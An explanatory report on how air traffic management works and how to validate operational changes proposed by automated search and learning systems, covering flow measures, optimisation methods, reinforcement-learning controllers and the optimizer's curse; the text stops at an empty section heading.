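# Validating machine-proposed operational changes in air traffic management

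## How air traffic is managed and what counts as a change

Air traffic management is the planning and direction of flights so that aircraft keep a safe distance from one another and no airport or block of airspace receives more traffic than its controllers can handle. Eurocontrol's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) divides it into airspace management, traffic flow and capacity management, and air traffic control. Eurocontrol is the intergovernmental organisation whose Network Manager coordinates traffic flows across Europe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the equivalent work and also runs air traffic control.

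Computers have long counted and forecast traffic for the people who manage it. Some software now also suggests reroutes, delays or new airspace layouts that a human planner might not have considered. An *operational change* is any alteration to how traffic is handled, from one flight's route to a permanent airspace layout. A *proposal* is an operational change that software has suggested but nobody has yet put into effect, and a *proposing system* is the software that searches for proposals and ranks them. The FAA began limited operation of one such system, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. SMART uses about 200 data streams on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing to predict where problems will arise, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

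### Layers of protection

In the operational concept it put before a conference in 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, describes three layers of protection against collision: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Strategic conflict management covers both airspace design and flow management, which happen on very different timescales, so it is easier to count four layers. The times given here are rough, since ICAO describes a continuum from the earliest planning to the last avoiding action.

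*Airspace design* happens months to years before a flight. Designers lay out routes, draw the boundaries between controllers' areas and write the procedures for each.

*Flow management* means comparing the flights that airlines plan with the number that each airport and area can take, from days to hours ahead. Eurocontrol starts earlier for foreseeable events such as air shows and military exercises, in a strategic phase that ends seven days before the day of operations. A pre-tactical phase covers the remaining six days, and a tactical phase on the day itself adjusts the plan for weather, missing staff or failed equipment. Afterwards, analysts compare the expected delay and extra distance with the actual figures.

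*Separation* is the controller's work of preventing two aircraft from coming too close in the next few minutes. ICAO breaks it into steps: detect the conflict from present positions and predicted paths, find a solution, communicate it to the aircraft, and monitor the result.

*Collision avoidance* is for cases in which separation has already failed. Equipment on board warns the pilots, seconds ahead, to climb or descend.

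Each of the earlier layers exists partly to reduce the work left for the next one. ICAO states this for the strategic layer, whose measures should reduce the need for separation to a level the designers have chosen. ICAO also excludes collision avoidance systems when it determines how safe separation has to be, so a planner cannot defend a risky reroute by pointing to the collision avoidance equipment on board. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, cautioned in its response to the concept that system design has to respect the differences between the layers.

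### Sector, capacity, separation and flow measure

A *sector* is a block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles. The United States divides its high-altitude traffic among 22 regional centres, each with many sectors.

The *declared capacity* of a sector is the number of aircraft that it may receive in a given period, such as an hour or a quarter of an hour. This limit depends more on the controllers than on the sector's geometry. Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASPaeroFlow* that controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and that a sector is overloaded when it contains more flights than they can handle. Capacity varies between sectors, and the invented example later in this report uses ten aircraft per quarter of an hour.

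The nearest American equivalent is the Monitor Alert Parameter, which triggers attention but does not cap traffic. The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* bases the value on a model of controller workload and lets staff change it for thunderstorms, turbulence or a failed navigation aid. The alert has to look at least one hour ahead, and the FAA recommends one and a half to two and a half hours. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) reported that the FAA's flow management system predicted demand in a sector minute by minute and declared an alert for any 15-minute interval in which demand exceeded the value.

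A *separation minimum* is the smallest permitted distance between two aircraft, horizontally or vertically. Typical values under radar control are three to five miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, according to the magazine Flying. Two aircraft need only one of these distances between them. If two jets fly towards each other at 450 knots each, the gap between them shrinks at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute, which is five miles in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore have to act minutes before the minimum would be breached.

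A *flow measure* is a restriction that delays or reroutes a group of flights to keep demand below capacity, though European Union law uses the term more widely, for any action to manage flow and capacity. In Europe, the usual form is called a regulation. Each affected flight receives a departure slot and waits on the ground until then. Beiser and colleagues note that the algorithm assigning the slots works on a first planned, first served basis. Other measures set a minimum interval between departures or a minimum distance between successive aircraft. The most severe measure is a zero-rate regulation, which accepts no flights. If the Brussels control centre becomes unavailable, for instance, Eurocontrol's procedure normally limits the first such regulation to two hours, with an update from local staff every 30 minutes.

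Eurocontrol's staff are supposed to try first to fit capacity to demand, for example by splitting a busy sector between two teams. They use flow measures, which restrict demand, only when those options have run out.

### Four kinds of operational change

How much an operational change can be checked depends largely on how long it lasts and how many flights it affects.

| Kind of change | Example | Who decides | Time to check | How to undo it |
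|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off action on one flight | Send one flight around a busy sector | Local traffic managers; the controller once the flight is airborne | Minutes to hours | Simple before take-off; in flight, a new instruction and some wasted fuel |
| Plan for one day | Limit entries to a sector for an afternoon | The local flow manager, or a network-wide body if several centres are involved | Hours to days | Cancel it, and deal with the traffic that it held back |
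| Standing rule or algorithm | A new separation minimum or slot allocation method | The aviation authority or network operator | Months to years | Withdraw it and retrain staff; many flights have used it by then |
| Permanent airspace structure | A new route or sector boundary | The state and its air traffic service, with their neighbours | Months to years | Redesign the airspace again |

SMART's suggestions about individual flights belong in the first row. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facility concerned. The facility's managers decide whether to act on each one, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The check can be quick because it covers one path through a few sectors at a known time.

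A day's plan is decided more collectively. Eurocontrol holds daily conferences with the Network Manager, control centres, airlines, airports and, where affected, the military. If they cannot agree on a regulation, the centre's own flow management staff decide. The Network Manager is responsible for measures that span several centres, such as a cap on cruising levels. Staff can test a measure in a simulator before applying it to the live system, and the forecasting tool for this reaches six days ahead.

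A day's measure continues to affect traffic after it is cancelled. Flights held on the ground are then ready to leave at the same time, and the article *ATFM Regulations* warns that when one control unit lifts its regulation, bunches of traffic can reach another. The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026 was a far larger case. The FAA held departing aircraft on the ground for about four hours because of a telecommunications failure. By 8 p.m. Eastern time, more than 10,000 flights had been delayed and 5,000 cancelled that day, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection with its product. IBTimes UK's *Why Is There a Nationwide Ground Stop Today?* (2026) noted that airlines may need time to reposition aircraft after such an order ends.

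A standing rule applies to every flight that meets its conditions, so its author has to think about cases that have not happened yet. In 2015 the FAA extended three-mile separation, in place of five, to airspace up to about 23,000 feet. AIN's *FAA Expands Use of 3-nm Separation at Mid-Altitudes* (2015) reports that the agency relied on mathematical analysis, simulation and flight tests. Algorithms also change. FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* records that the agency replaced its old formula for sector alert values, which used a table of average flight times through a sector, with the present workload method. Eurocontrol has run a trial of a slot allocation method based on how many aircraft occupy a sector, whereas the existing method counts entries.

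Rule changes can take many years. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes enhanced flight vision, which shows pilots a sensor image of the runway in poor visibility. The FAA first certified such equipment in 2001 but did not publish a general rule letting pilots rely on it without special approval until December 2016.

Changes to permanent airspace structures often start with a recurring problem. When the same sector triggers alerts at the same hour every day, the FAA requires further analysis, which may lead to a recommendation to change the sector's design. If the local facility cannot solve the problem, it sends a study to the regional office, which has 60 days to forward a draft action plan to the command centre. Building and introducing the new layout takes longer. Under the European Union's (2019) network rules, member states are responsible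 for route design and the Network Manager supports them. A new boundary also requires new charts, new data in aircraft and control centres, and new training, and reversing the change would require all of these again.

The four rows overlap. For example, a sector split for one afternoon is part of a day's plan, but the same split made permanent is a new airspace structure. The boundary is identical in both cases, but the permanent one has to work in every season and with every mix of traffic.

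### How an error in one layer burdens the next

In an invented example, two neighbouring sectors, West and East, each have a declared capacity of ten aircraft per 15 minutes. Between 14:00 and 14:15, airlines plan to send thirteen flights into West and eight into East. A system proposes moving three of West's flights to a route through East. This would bring West down to its limit of ten but put East at eleven, one over its limit.

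The fault in this proposal is that it puts too many flights in one sector. Every new path may stay well over five miles from all other traffic in the forecast, so a test that checked only for conflicts would pass it. Moving two flights and holding the third on the ground for 15 minutes would have left both sectors at ten, provided West had room in the following 15 minutes.

One aircraft over the limit adds work but is not an emergency. Ten aircraft in a sector form 45 pairs, and eleven form 55. The extra effort is smaller than that increase suggests because most pairs never come near each other, but the controller still has to check that each new pair is harmless. She keeps full authority to turn aircraft, slow them down or ask West to hold one back. Each of these actions takes attention when she has least to spare, and asking West to hold an aircraft returns the surplus to the sector that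 the reroute was meant to relieve. The forecast may also be wrong. ICAO accepts that nobody can model with certainty how one action will affect the overall flow of traffic, and a few early or late arrivals could turn eleven aircraft into thirteen.

US officials have stressed the human role in answer to public worry about SMART. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, as quoted in FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The same article describes the tool as a way to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Human control is a real safeguard, because a controller can repair many bad flow decisions and a local manager can refuse them before the aircraft leave. But someone has already decided how many aircraft the controller will have to separate. A tool built only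 to save time can therefore affect safety, for better or worse, by changing controllers' workload. A good reroute, for example, would have reduced the pressure on West without straining East.

### Approving a proposal and approving a proposing system

A traffic manager can check the hypothetical reroute thoroughly enough to decide whether to approve it. She knows which flights and sectors it involves, so she can find the fault by counting entries to East. If she approves it by mistake, the effects end with that afternoon's traffic.

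Approving the software that produces proposals is a different decision from approving a single proposal. The approver has to judge proposals that do not exist yet, for weather and traffic that nobody has seen, and needs to know how often they would overload a neighbouring sector and how often reviewers would notice. Even a low failure rate matters. If a system makes 200 proposals a day and one in a thousand is both harmful and accepted, a harmful change gets through every five days on average, although nearly all the suggestions each reviewer sees are good. A later version of the software may also behave differently from the one the approver examined. In the terms of the table, a proposing system is a standing algorithm even when everything it suggests is a one-off action on one flight, so it needs the slower kind of scrutiny.

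Both questions have come up over SMART. Local managers answer the first each time they accept or decline a recommendation. More than two dozen members of Congress raised the second in a letter of 9 October 2026, asking about the planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before nationwide use. On 10 November, the FAA announced SMART's expansion to all 22 regional centres. AVweb found no answer in the announcement to the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

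## How automated search finds proposals

A proposing system starts from the planned flights and the declared capacities. It generates possible changes, calculates how each would alter the traffic, and scores the results. Systems differ mainly in which changes they can consider and how many plans they examine. Some methods can prove that no better plan exists within their model of the traffic, but methods that can handle a full day of European traffic generally can't provide that proof.

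### The search problem

The *decision variables* are what the software may change. In flow management, they are usually each flight's departure delay and route, the flow measures in force, and the sector boundaries. Each flow measure has its own variables: where and when it applies, which flights it covers, and how many of them may enter per hour.

The *objective* is the quantity the software minimises or maximises, such as total delay. *Constraints* restrict the plans. A plan that breaks a hard constraint is unacceptable however well it scores. Breaking a soft constraint only adds a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. Designers can treat declared capacity as a hard or soft constraint. If they make it soft, the best-scoring plan may still overload some sectors.

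The search is difficult because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of flights, and a summer day in Europe has more than 20,000 flights. If each of 20 flights can keep its plan, take another route or accept one of two delays, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

### An example with three sectors

Suppose that the airlines' plans put Sector North 12 flights over capacity in one hour and Sector East 6 over capacity an hour later. The software can reroute a flight around both sectors through a third, South. South has 30 flights planned and a capacity of 38, so it can take 8 more. The software can also hold a flight on the ground until North's busy hour has passed. Assume that North has room for the delayed flights afterwards, but that a delay does not help East because East stays busy for longer.

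Two planners, each responsible for one sector, would find 12 flights to move out of North and 6 to move out of East. If they choose different flights, they make 18 interventions. East's 6 flights and 2 of North's go through South, and North's other 10 wait on the ground. The order also matters, because if North's planner acts first and fills South with 8 flights that never enter East, South has no room for East's 6.

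However, six flights cross both sectors. Rerouting those six solves East's whole problem and half of North's, and six more interventions solve the rest, for a total of 12. This is the minimum, because North alone has to lose 12 flights and each intervention removes only one.

The software can find this plan without any rule about shared flights. For each flight, let *r* be 1 if the software reroutes it and 0 if not, and let *d* be 1 if the software delays it and 0 if not. The problem is then:

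- minimise the total of *r* + *d* over all flights;
- for each flight, *r* + *d* is at most 1;
- over the flights through North, *r* + *d* adds up to at least 12;
- over the flights through East, *r* adds up to at least 6;
- over all flights, *r* adds up to at most 8.

Rerouting a shared flight counts towards both the North and East totals, so any plan with only 12 interventions has to include all six shared flights. Several plans tie at 12. If the designers also ask for as few delays as possible, the software reroutes eight flights, including the shared six, and delays four others, which leaves South exactly full.

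Here, a proposal is *non-obvious* when its gain comes from interactions that a planner handling one sector at a time does not see. The 18 interventions are the worst case, since North's planner might pick some of the shared flights by luck. The better plan is not hard to understand, since either planner can confirm the saving by counting once someone points out the six flights.

### Integer programming and answer set programming

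The example is an *integer program* because its variables are whole numbers and its objective and constraints are simple sums. A standard solver first drops the whole-number requirement, as if half a flight could go through South. The best score for this easier problem is a bound that no real plan can beat. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and calculates a new bound for each. It discards a branch when the bound shows that no plan in it can beat the best complete plan so far.

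When no branches are left, the solver has proved that its best plan is optimal for the model. If it runs out of time, the gap between the bound and the best plan shows how much improvement might be possible. In the example the bound is 12, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds a plan with 12 interventions.

In *answer set programming*, the programmer writes logical rules that define a plan, for instance that each flight has exactly one route and that no sector holds more flights than its capacity. The software first fills in these rules with every flight, sector and time, a step called grounding. A solver then searches for plans that satisfy all the rules, and further rules rank the plans it finds. If the solver finishes, the result has the same guarantee as in integer programming.

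The search often does not finish. Even if the software may only delay flights, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming*, tried both approaches on small artificial networks, with 10 to 100 flights generated from historical traffic patterns. They allowed 30 minutes for each problem. They also wrote an imitation of CASA, the European slot allocation system, which delays one flight at a time.

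The networks averaged 92 overloads before any action. The best answer set version reduced this to 23, with 211 hours of delay. The integer program left 49 overloads, with 129 hours of delay, but it could not change sector boundaries, so the comparison does not show which technique is better in general. The CASA imitation removed every overload but caused 2,353 hours of delay. The answer set solver usually reached the time limit, so its figures are for the best plans it had found by then, which were not proven optimal.

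Giving the solver more freedom made the results worse. When it could choose any route, any delay and any arrangement of sectors, its plans averaged 112 overloads, more than if it had done nothing. Versions with unrestricted rerouting also used about 5.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.4 for those that chose from four prepared routes. Designers therefore have a practical reason to narrow the options before the search. Any optimum is then only the best of the remaining plans, and the designers may have excluded a better one.

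### Solving one overload at a time

Beiser and colleagues built a later system, ASPaeroFlow, for problems too large to solve exactly. It uses the exact solver only on small pieces:

1. Find the earliest overload of the day.
2. Take two flights that contribute to it. List up to three routes for each, and delays of up to five time steps, which is 75 minutes if a step is 15 minutes.
3. Add the option of splitting the overloaded sector in two.
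4. Find the best combination. The solver compares overload first, then arrival delay, then the number of open sectors, and finally how far the plan departs from the original one.
5. Keep the result if it lowers the total overload in the whole airspace. Otherwise allow longer delays and try again. After ten failures, consider one flight alone.

With the default settings, each small problem has at most 648 combinations, from 18 options for each of two flights and two for the sector. The solver can find the best combination for each problem, but together these may not produce the best plan for the day. Beiser and colleagues state that ASPaeroFlow does not guarantee a global optimum.

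They do prove that the procedure always stops and that, if every point in the network can take at least one aircraft, the final plan has no overload. Capacity is thus a hard constraint on the finished plan, although the solver may pass through overloaded plans on the way. The proof relies on the software being able, as a last resort, to postpone a flight until all the others have landed, so it does not rule out very long delays.

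The tests covered 1,889 problems. Most were artificial, with 1,000 to 31,622 flights, and in many of them the researchers had cut capacity far below normal. Within 30 minutes, the default version removed all overload in 1,717 problems, the CASA imitation in 1,481, and the integer program in 263.

Much of the improvement came from splitting sectors. One test case used a typical day for part of the European network, with 3,157 flights. Both the full system and a version that could only delay and reroute flights cleared every overload, but the restricted version needed about 310 times as much arrival delay. A split made for one overload can stay in place and prevent later ones, whereas a delayed flight may cause a new overload further on. The extra capacity from a split depends on having a second team of controllers for the new sector, which the model assumes is available.

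The experiments also compared planning sectors and flights together with a two-stage version that split sectors first and moved flights only if overloads remained. Splitting alone was insufficient in 1,318 problems. Among those, the joint version had the better plan in 864 and the two-stage version in 441, but the two-stage version cleared all overload slightly more often, in 1,171 problems against 1,154.

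### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

Other methods improve whole plans by trial and error. *Simulated annealing* starts with one plan and changes it at random, for example by delaying a flight. It keeps every change that improves the score. Under the usual rule, it also keeps a change that lowers the score with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the loss in score and T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. A change that loses 15 points has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 15 and a 5% chance when T is 5. Accepting worse plans early in the run helps the search leave a *local optimum*, a plan that no small change improves although better plans exist elsewhere.

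*Evolutionary search* starts with a population of plans, combines parts of the better ones, adds random changes, and keeps the best results for the next round. Both methods suit problems where plans can only be scored by simulation, because they need only the score. In a run of limited length, neither can prove that its answer is optimal or determine how far from optimal it might be.

### Tree search over flow measures

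ASPaeroFlow chooses delays and routes for individual flights. European flow managers mostly apply regulations, and the slot system then calculates the delays. Hoang and Delahaye (2025), in *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic*, argue that this arrangement is still in use after decades of research on better slot allocation because it is stable. Flight plans and weather forecasts change all day, so if software recalculated an optimal set of delays every 15 minutes, airlines and airports would have to keep processing new departure times. Hoang and Delahaye therefore keep the existing slot allocation method and search for better regulations to use as its input.

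The difficulty is that regulations interact, an effect called *regulation cascading*. A flight delayed to protect one sector also arrives late in every sector after that, where it may cause a new overload. When several regulations apply to the same flight, CASA gives it the longest of the delays, so it reaches the other regulated sectors at times that the designers of those regulations did not expect.

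Hoang and Delahaye's system, RegulationZero, applies regulations one after another and recalculates the traffic each time. Its method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, best known from the board-game program AlphaZero. Each branch of the tree is a different next regulation, and a path through the tree is a complete plan. Hoang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation Zero 2*, describe an improved version, which works as follows:

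1. Choose an overloaded sector and period at random, with the worst overloads the most likely choices.
2. Group the flights involved by the sectors they cross. Two flights that each cross four sectors, with two in common, cross six different sectors between them, so their similarity is 2/6, or one third.
3. For the most promising groups, try several hourly entry rates. Run a first planned, first served slot allocation on the whole day's traffic for each, and keep the best few regulations.
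4. Select one of these, apply its delays and recalculate the overloads.
5. Repeat from the first step, up to 64 regulations deep. Then add up the gains and use the total to update the average value of every choice along the path.

Selection in the fourth step has to balance regulations that have done well so far against those that the search has hardly tried. The software picks the one with the highest value of

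Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average gain after choosing this regulation, P is an advance estimate of how promising it is, N is the number of times the search has chosen any regulation at this point, and n is the number of times it has chosen this one. The constant c was 64 in the experiments. If P is 0.2 and N is 16, an untried regulation gets a bonus of 51.2, while one tried three times gets 12.8. The search can therefore retry a regulation whose immediate result was poor, and that regulation's average rises if good regulations follow it.

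Hoang and colleagues tested the system on seven summer days in 2023, each with between 22,429 and 24,833 planned flights across Europe. The score counted ten points for each excess entry and one for each minute of delay. For every quarter-hour, the software compared the entries in the following hour with the sector's hourly capacity. These hours overlap, so one surplus flight can count up to four times. All methods had two and a half hours. The results for 3 August were:

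| Method | Improvement in score | Excess entries removed | Total delay (minutes) | Flights delayed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regulation Zero 2 | 5,921 | 1,481 | 8,889 | 258 |
| Simulated annealing | 3,808 | 564 | 1,832 | 445 |
| Evolutionary search | 699 | 113 | 431 | 109 |
| Cap each overloaded sector in turn | −142,734 | −7,844 | 64,294 | 1,226 |

The last method limits entries to the declared capacity wherever there is an overload, starting with the worst. It created far more excess than it removed, on this day and on the other six. Delayed flights piled up in other sectors, which then needed caps too.

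Regulation Zero 2 had the best score on every day. Hoang and colleagues report a 30 to 40% advantage over annealing, but the advantage in their daily results ranges from 41 to 99%. Regulation Zero 2 caused about five to six times as much total delay as annealing and concentrated it on fewer flights. On 3 August, the delay averaged 34 minutes per delayed flight, compared with 4 minutes for annealing.

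Which of the two 3 August plans is better depends on how many minutes of delay each excess entry counts as. Regulation Zero 2 is better at ten minutes, but the order reverses below about 7.7. The designers chose this weight, and no search method can determine whether it is right.

Capacity is also a soft constraint in this score. In the 2025 tests, the overloads on 18 July 2023 gave a starting score of 567,970, and RegulationZero's plan for the whole day improved it by 79,972, or 14%. Most of the overload penalty remained, because the plan still left some sectors over capacity.

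The best evidence for the value of looking ahead comes from Hoang and colleagues, who tested a version of the system that did not look ahead and always chose the regulation with the largest immediate gain. On four test days, with 40 regulations in each plan, this version achieved only 27 to 48% of the full system's improvement.

Another test covered 5,620 groups of flights. A simple measure of how much a group contributed to overloaded periods predicted the relief in those periods fairly well, but it was almost unrelated to the improvement across the whole network. As in the North and East example, looking at one sector gives little indication of which flights are worth moving.

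The 2025 experiments suggest the same. RegulationZero improved the score by 817 when it could consider only the three worst overloads at each step, by 4,929 with six, and by 11,264 with twelve. Some regulations in its plans made the score worse at first but rearranged the traffic so that a later one could improve it more. A flow manager who judged each regulation by its immediate effect would probably have rejected those regulations.

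Tree search does not always outperform annealing, however. Over the whole day of 23 July 2023, RegulationZero beat annealing by 9,888 to 6,452. When Hoang and Delahaye limited the problem to the three hours from 10:00, annealing won by 4,061 to 2,017, and it also won over six hours. Hoang and colleagues therefore recommend their method for continent-wide problems and not for a single control centre.

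The method does not prove that its plan is optimal, and in the 2026 tests the plans were often still improving when time ran out. Hoang and colleagues used their own version of the slot allocation software and have not yet run the plans on R-NEST, Eurocontrol's simulator. The scores show how the search methods compare under the same simplified conditions, but do not measure how much the plans would reduce delay or overload in operation.

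### Planning for aircraft already in flight

Controllers need answers in seconds or minutes, for a small number of aircraft. *Reinforcement learning* is one candidate for this work. A program controls simulated traffic many thousands of times, receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, and gradually adjusts its rules for choosing actions. Training is slow, but the finished program can respond almost at once. Training does not guarantee that any particular response will be good, and the only evidence of the program's quality is how well it has performed in the situations used to test it.

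*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems. It is hard to tell why a trained program chose an action. Some programs issue a stream of tiny changes to heading or speed, which a controller could not reasonably read out over the radio. Researchers also tend to simplify the simulated airspace to make training work. Optimisation has a similar weakness, since a mathematically valid path may look erratic to a controller, and the preference for tidy manoeuvres is hard to express as a score.

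Kent and colleagues propose a rules-based system, Agent Mallard, which tests its plans in simulation before issuing any instruction. It is meant for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. The two outer lanes are therefore seven miles apart, and because aircraft may stray up to one mile from their lane, two aircraft on opposite sides stay at least five miles apart. With fixed lanes, Mallard can choose among a few lanes, levels and speeds instead of considering every possible heading.

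The system first gives each aircraft its most efficient route and simulates the sector for up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds, with slow responses from pilots, and with a loss of radio contact in which the aircraft receive no new instructions for 15 minutes. If two aircraft come too close in any of these cases, the search begins:

1. Take the earliest conflict and classify it by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative direction and relative speed. There are 36 combinations.
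2. Try the first manoeuvre on a ranked list for that type of conflict. For two aircraft flying head-on at the same level, this is to offset both of them sideways.
3. Insert the manoeuvre into the two flight plans and simulate the whole sector again.
4. If there are no conflicts left, accept the plan. If there are, go on to the next one in the same way.
5. If three successive repairs have not produced a safe plan, undo the latest and try the next manoeuvre on its list. This is called *backtracking*.

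Suppose a sideways offset keeps two aircraft apart but puts one of them in conflict with a third. Mallard tries to repair the new conflict, and if it cannot, it goes back and replaces the offset, perhaps with a descent. A rule against reversing an earlier decision, such as sending an aircraft left after sending it right, stops the search from looping.

The search always ends, because the lists are finite and the depth is limited. It accepts the first safe plan it finds, so a shorter or simpler one may exist. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure. Four unrelated conflicts that each need their own repair would exceed the limit of three repairs, although the designers can raise it.

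"Safe" here means free of conflicts in the simulated cases. Kent and colleagues have so far run Mallard on only a few simple scenarios and give no performance figures, though UK controllers have reviewed its logic. Mallard's proposals are also less novel than those of the flow planners, because it only combines manoeuvres from a list that experts helped to write.

### An older system with airline users

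NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes software reached working users long before these systems, in a trial that American Airlines began in 2012 at its operations centre in Fort Worth, Texas. Airlines plan routes around storms an hour or more before departure, so a detour can become unnecessary if the weather moves. The software repeatedly checked flights in the air for a simple shortcut that would avoid the current storms and save at least five minutes, allowing for wind. It also showed possible conflicts with other traffic and the load on the sectors along the new route. An airline dispatcher reviewed each suggestion and could send it to the crew, who had to ask air traffic control for the change. NASA later extended the approach to the whole continental United States and to groups of flights that could share one new route.

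The original search considered one flight at a time, so most of its suggestions were more obvious than the North and East example. A dispatcher with enough time could have found the same shortcuts on a map. The software was useful because dispatchers handle many flights at once and are busiest when the weather is bad.

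## Why a high-scoring proposal can be wrong

A proposal's score is calculated from a model of the traffic. It can mislead when the search missed a better plan, the objective leaves out something important, the model is inaccurate, or the traffic changes after the calculation. A longer search helps only with missed plans, and it can make the effect of an inaccurate model worse.

### Searches that stop too early

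Most search methods return the best plan they have found when time runs out. If the score is still rising, the search is unfinished, but even a score that has leveled off may not be the best possible. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, annealing and evolutionary search stopped improving about halfway through the two-and-a-half-hour runs, but tree search found plans with much better scores for the same days.

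It is a more reliable sign if repeated runs from different random starting points give different scores, a second method finds a better plan, or an exact solver reports a large gap between the plan's score and its bound on the best possible score. Engineers can then restart the search, run it for longer or hand its result to another method. Hoang and colleagues suggest using a tree search plan as the starting point for a method that adjusts individual flights, which might reduce the delay. But extra computing can bring little benefit. When Hoang and colleagues considered 5 overloads at each step instead of 20, the running time halved and the improvement in score fell by only 5 to 10%.

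Stopping the search early usually reduces efficiency but not safety, because a plan that meets every hard constraint is acceptable even if a better one exists. But if capacity is a soft constraint, stopping early may leave some sectors overloaded when a longer search would have relieved them.

### Costs missing from the objective

A high-scoring proposal can have harmful effects that the search's designers left out of the score. Regulation Zero 2's score counts only excess entries and minutes of delay, so two plans with equal overload and 8,000 minutes of delay each score the same, even if one spreads the delay over many airlines and the other puts most of it on a single airline. Hoang and colleagues cite other slot allocation models that include passenger connections, noise or fairness between airlines, so a score can include these factors.

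In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of omitting workload from the objective. They trained a program to steer two simulated aircraft along their routes for 30 minutes using ten-degree turns. Without a penalty for giving instructions, the program issued an average of 113, or one every 16 seconds. With a penalty, it issued 14.5, and merging consecutive turns into single instructions reduced this to 7.2.

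Even a safety objective can be incomplete. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an optimisation program called Falcon on three exercises from the course for new controllers at NATS, the main British air traffic service. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum, but the assessor still graded its safety unsatisfactory. The course teaches controllers to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and Falcon repeatedly failed to do this. Of the four areas assessed, it passed only in handing over aircraft to neighbouring sectors at the agreed levels, which its designers had made a constraint.

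Developers can detect a harm that the score omits when the score improves but another measure gets worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises them to record measures of the real task separately from the reward used in training. For a flow plan, these could include instructions per controller, delay per airline and night flights over each town.

Designers can add a missing harm, such as night noise, to the objective or turn it into a constraint. Adding it to the objective requires a weight, and people may disagree about how much delay to accept for a quieter night. Hoang and colleagues varied the weight on overload and obtained plans with different balances between overload and delay. Managers can choose among such plans by comparing their consequences, which is easier than judging a weight in the abstract.

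### The best of many estimates is usually too high

Suppose that a system simulates 1,000 candidate changes. Their true savings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 minute per flight, so about half of them would increase delay. The simulated saving is the true saving plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution and are independent, the expected result for the highest-scoring candidate follows in three steps:

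1. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add. The simulated savings have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and therefore a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24 minutes.
2. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate therefore appears to save 3.24 × 2.24 = 7.2 minutes.
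3. True differences account for 1 of the 5 units of variance, so on average one fifth of a simulated saving is real. The best candidate truly saves about 7.2 ÷ 5 = 1.4 minutes.

The remaining 5.8 minutes are error, and there is about a 5% chance that the winning candidate would increase delay. The simulator in the example is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all 1,000 candidates. Picking the candidate with the highest score introduces bias, because that candidate probably has a large favourable error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

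The gap widens as the search grows:

| Candidates tested | Apparent saving of the best (minutes) | True saving of the best (minutes) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Searching more widely still finds better candidates in this example, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates adds only about 0.3 minutes of true saving, while the apparent saving grows by 1.4 minutes. In operation, this effect shows up as proposals regularly saving less than their scores predicted.

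One remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate towards the average of all candidates. When that average is zero, the analyst multiplies the simulated saving by

τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true savings and s is the standard deviation of the error. In the example the factor is 1/5, which reduces 7.2 minutes to 1.4. An analyst can estimate s by simulating the same candidate several times with different random events, and can then estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of all the scores.

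Shrinkage can also change which candidate ranks first. An apparent saving of 6 minutes with an error of 2 shrinks to 1.2 minutes, while one of 3 minutes with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.5. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more elaborate form of shrinkage reduced the bias in experiments at Meta, where teams tend to launch the product changes that tested best.

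The other remedy is to retest the winner on fresh scenarios. The new errors did not affect the selection, so the new result will on average equal the true saving. A single new run still has an error of 2 minutes, but the average of 16 runs has an error of 0.5 minutes. If analysts retest the top 20 candidates and again choose the one with the highest result, some of the bias returns.

### Errors in the simulator

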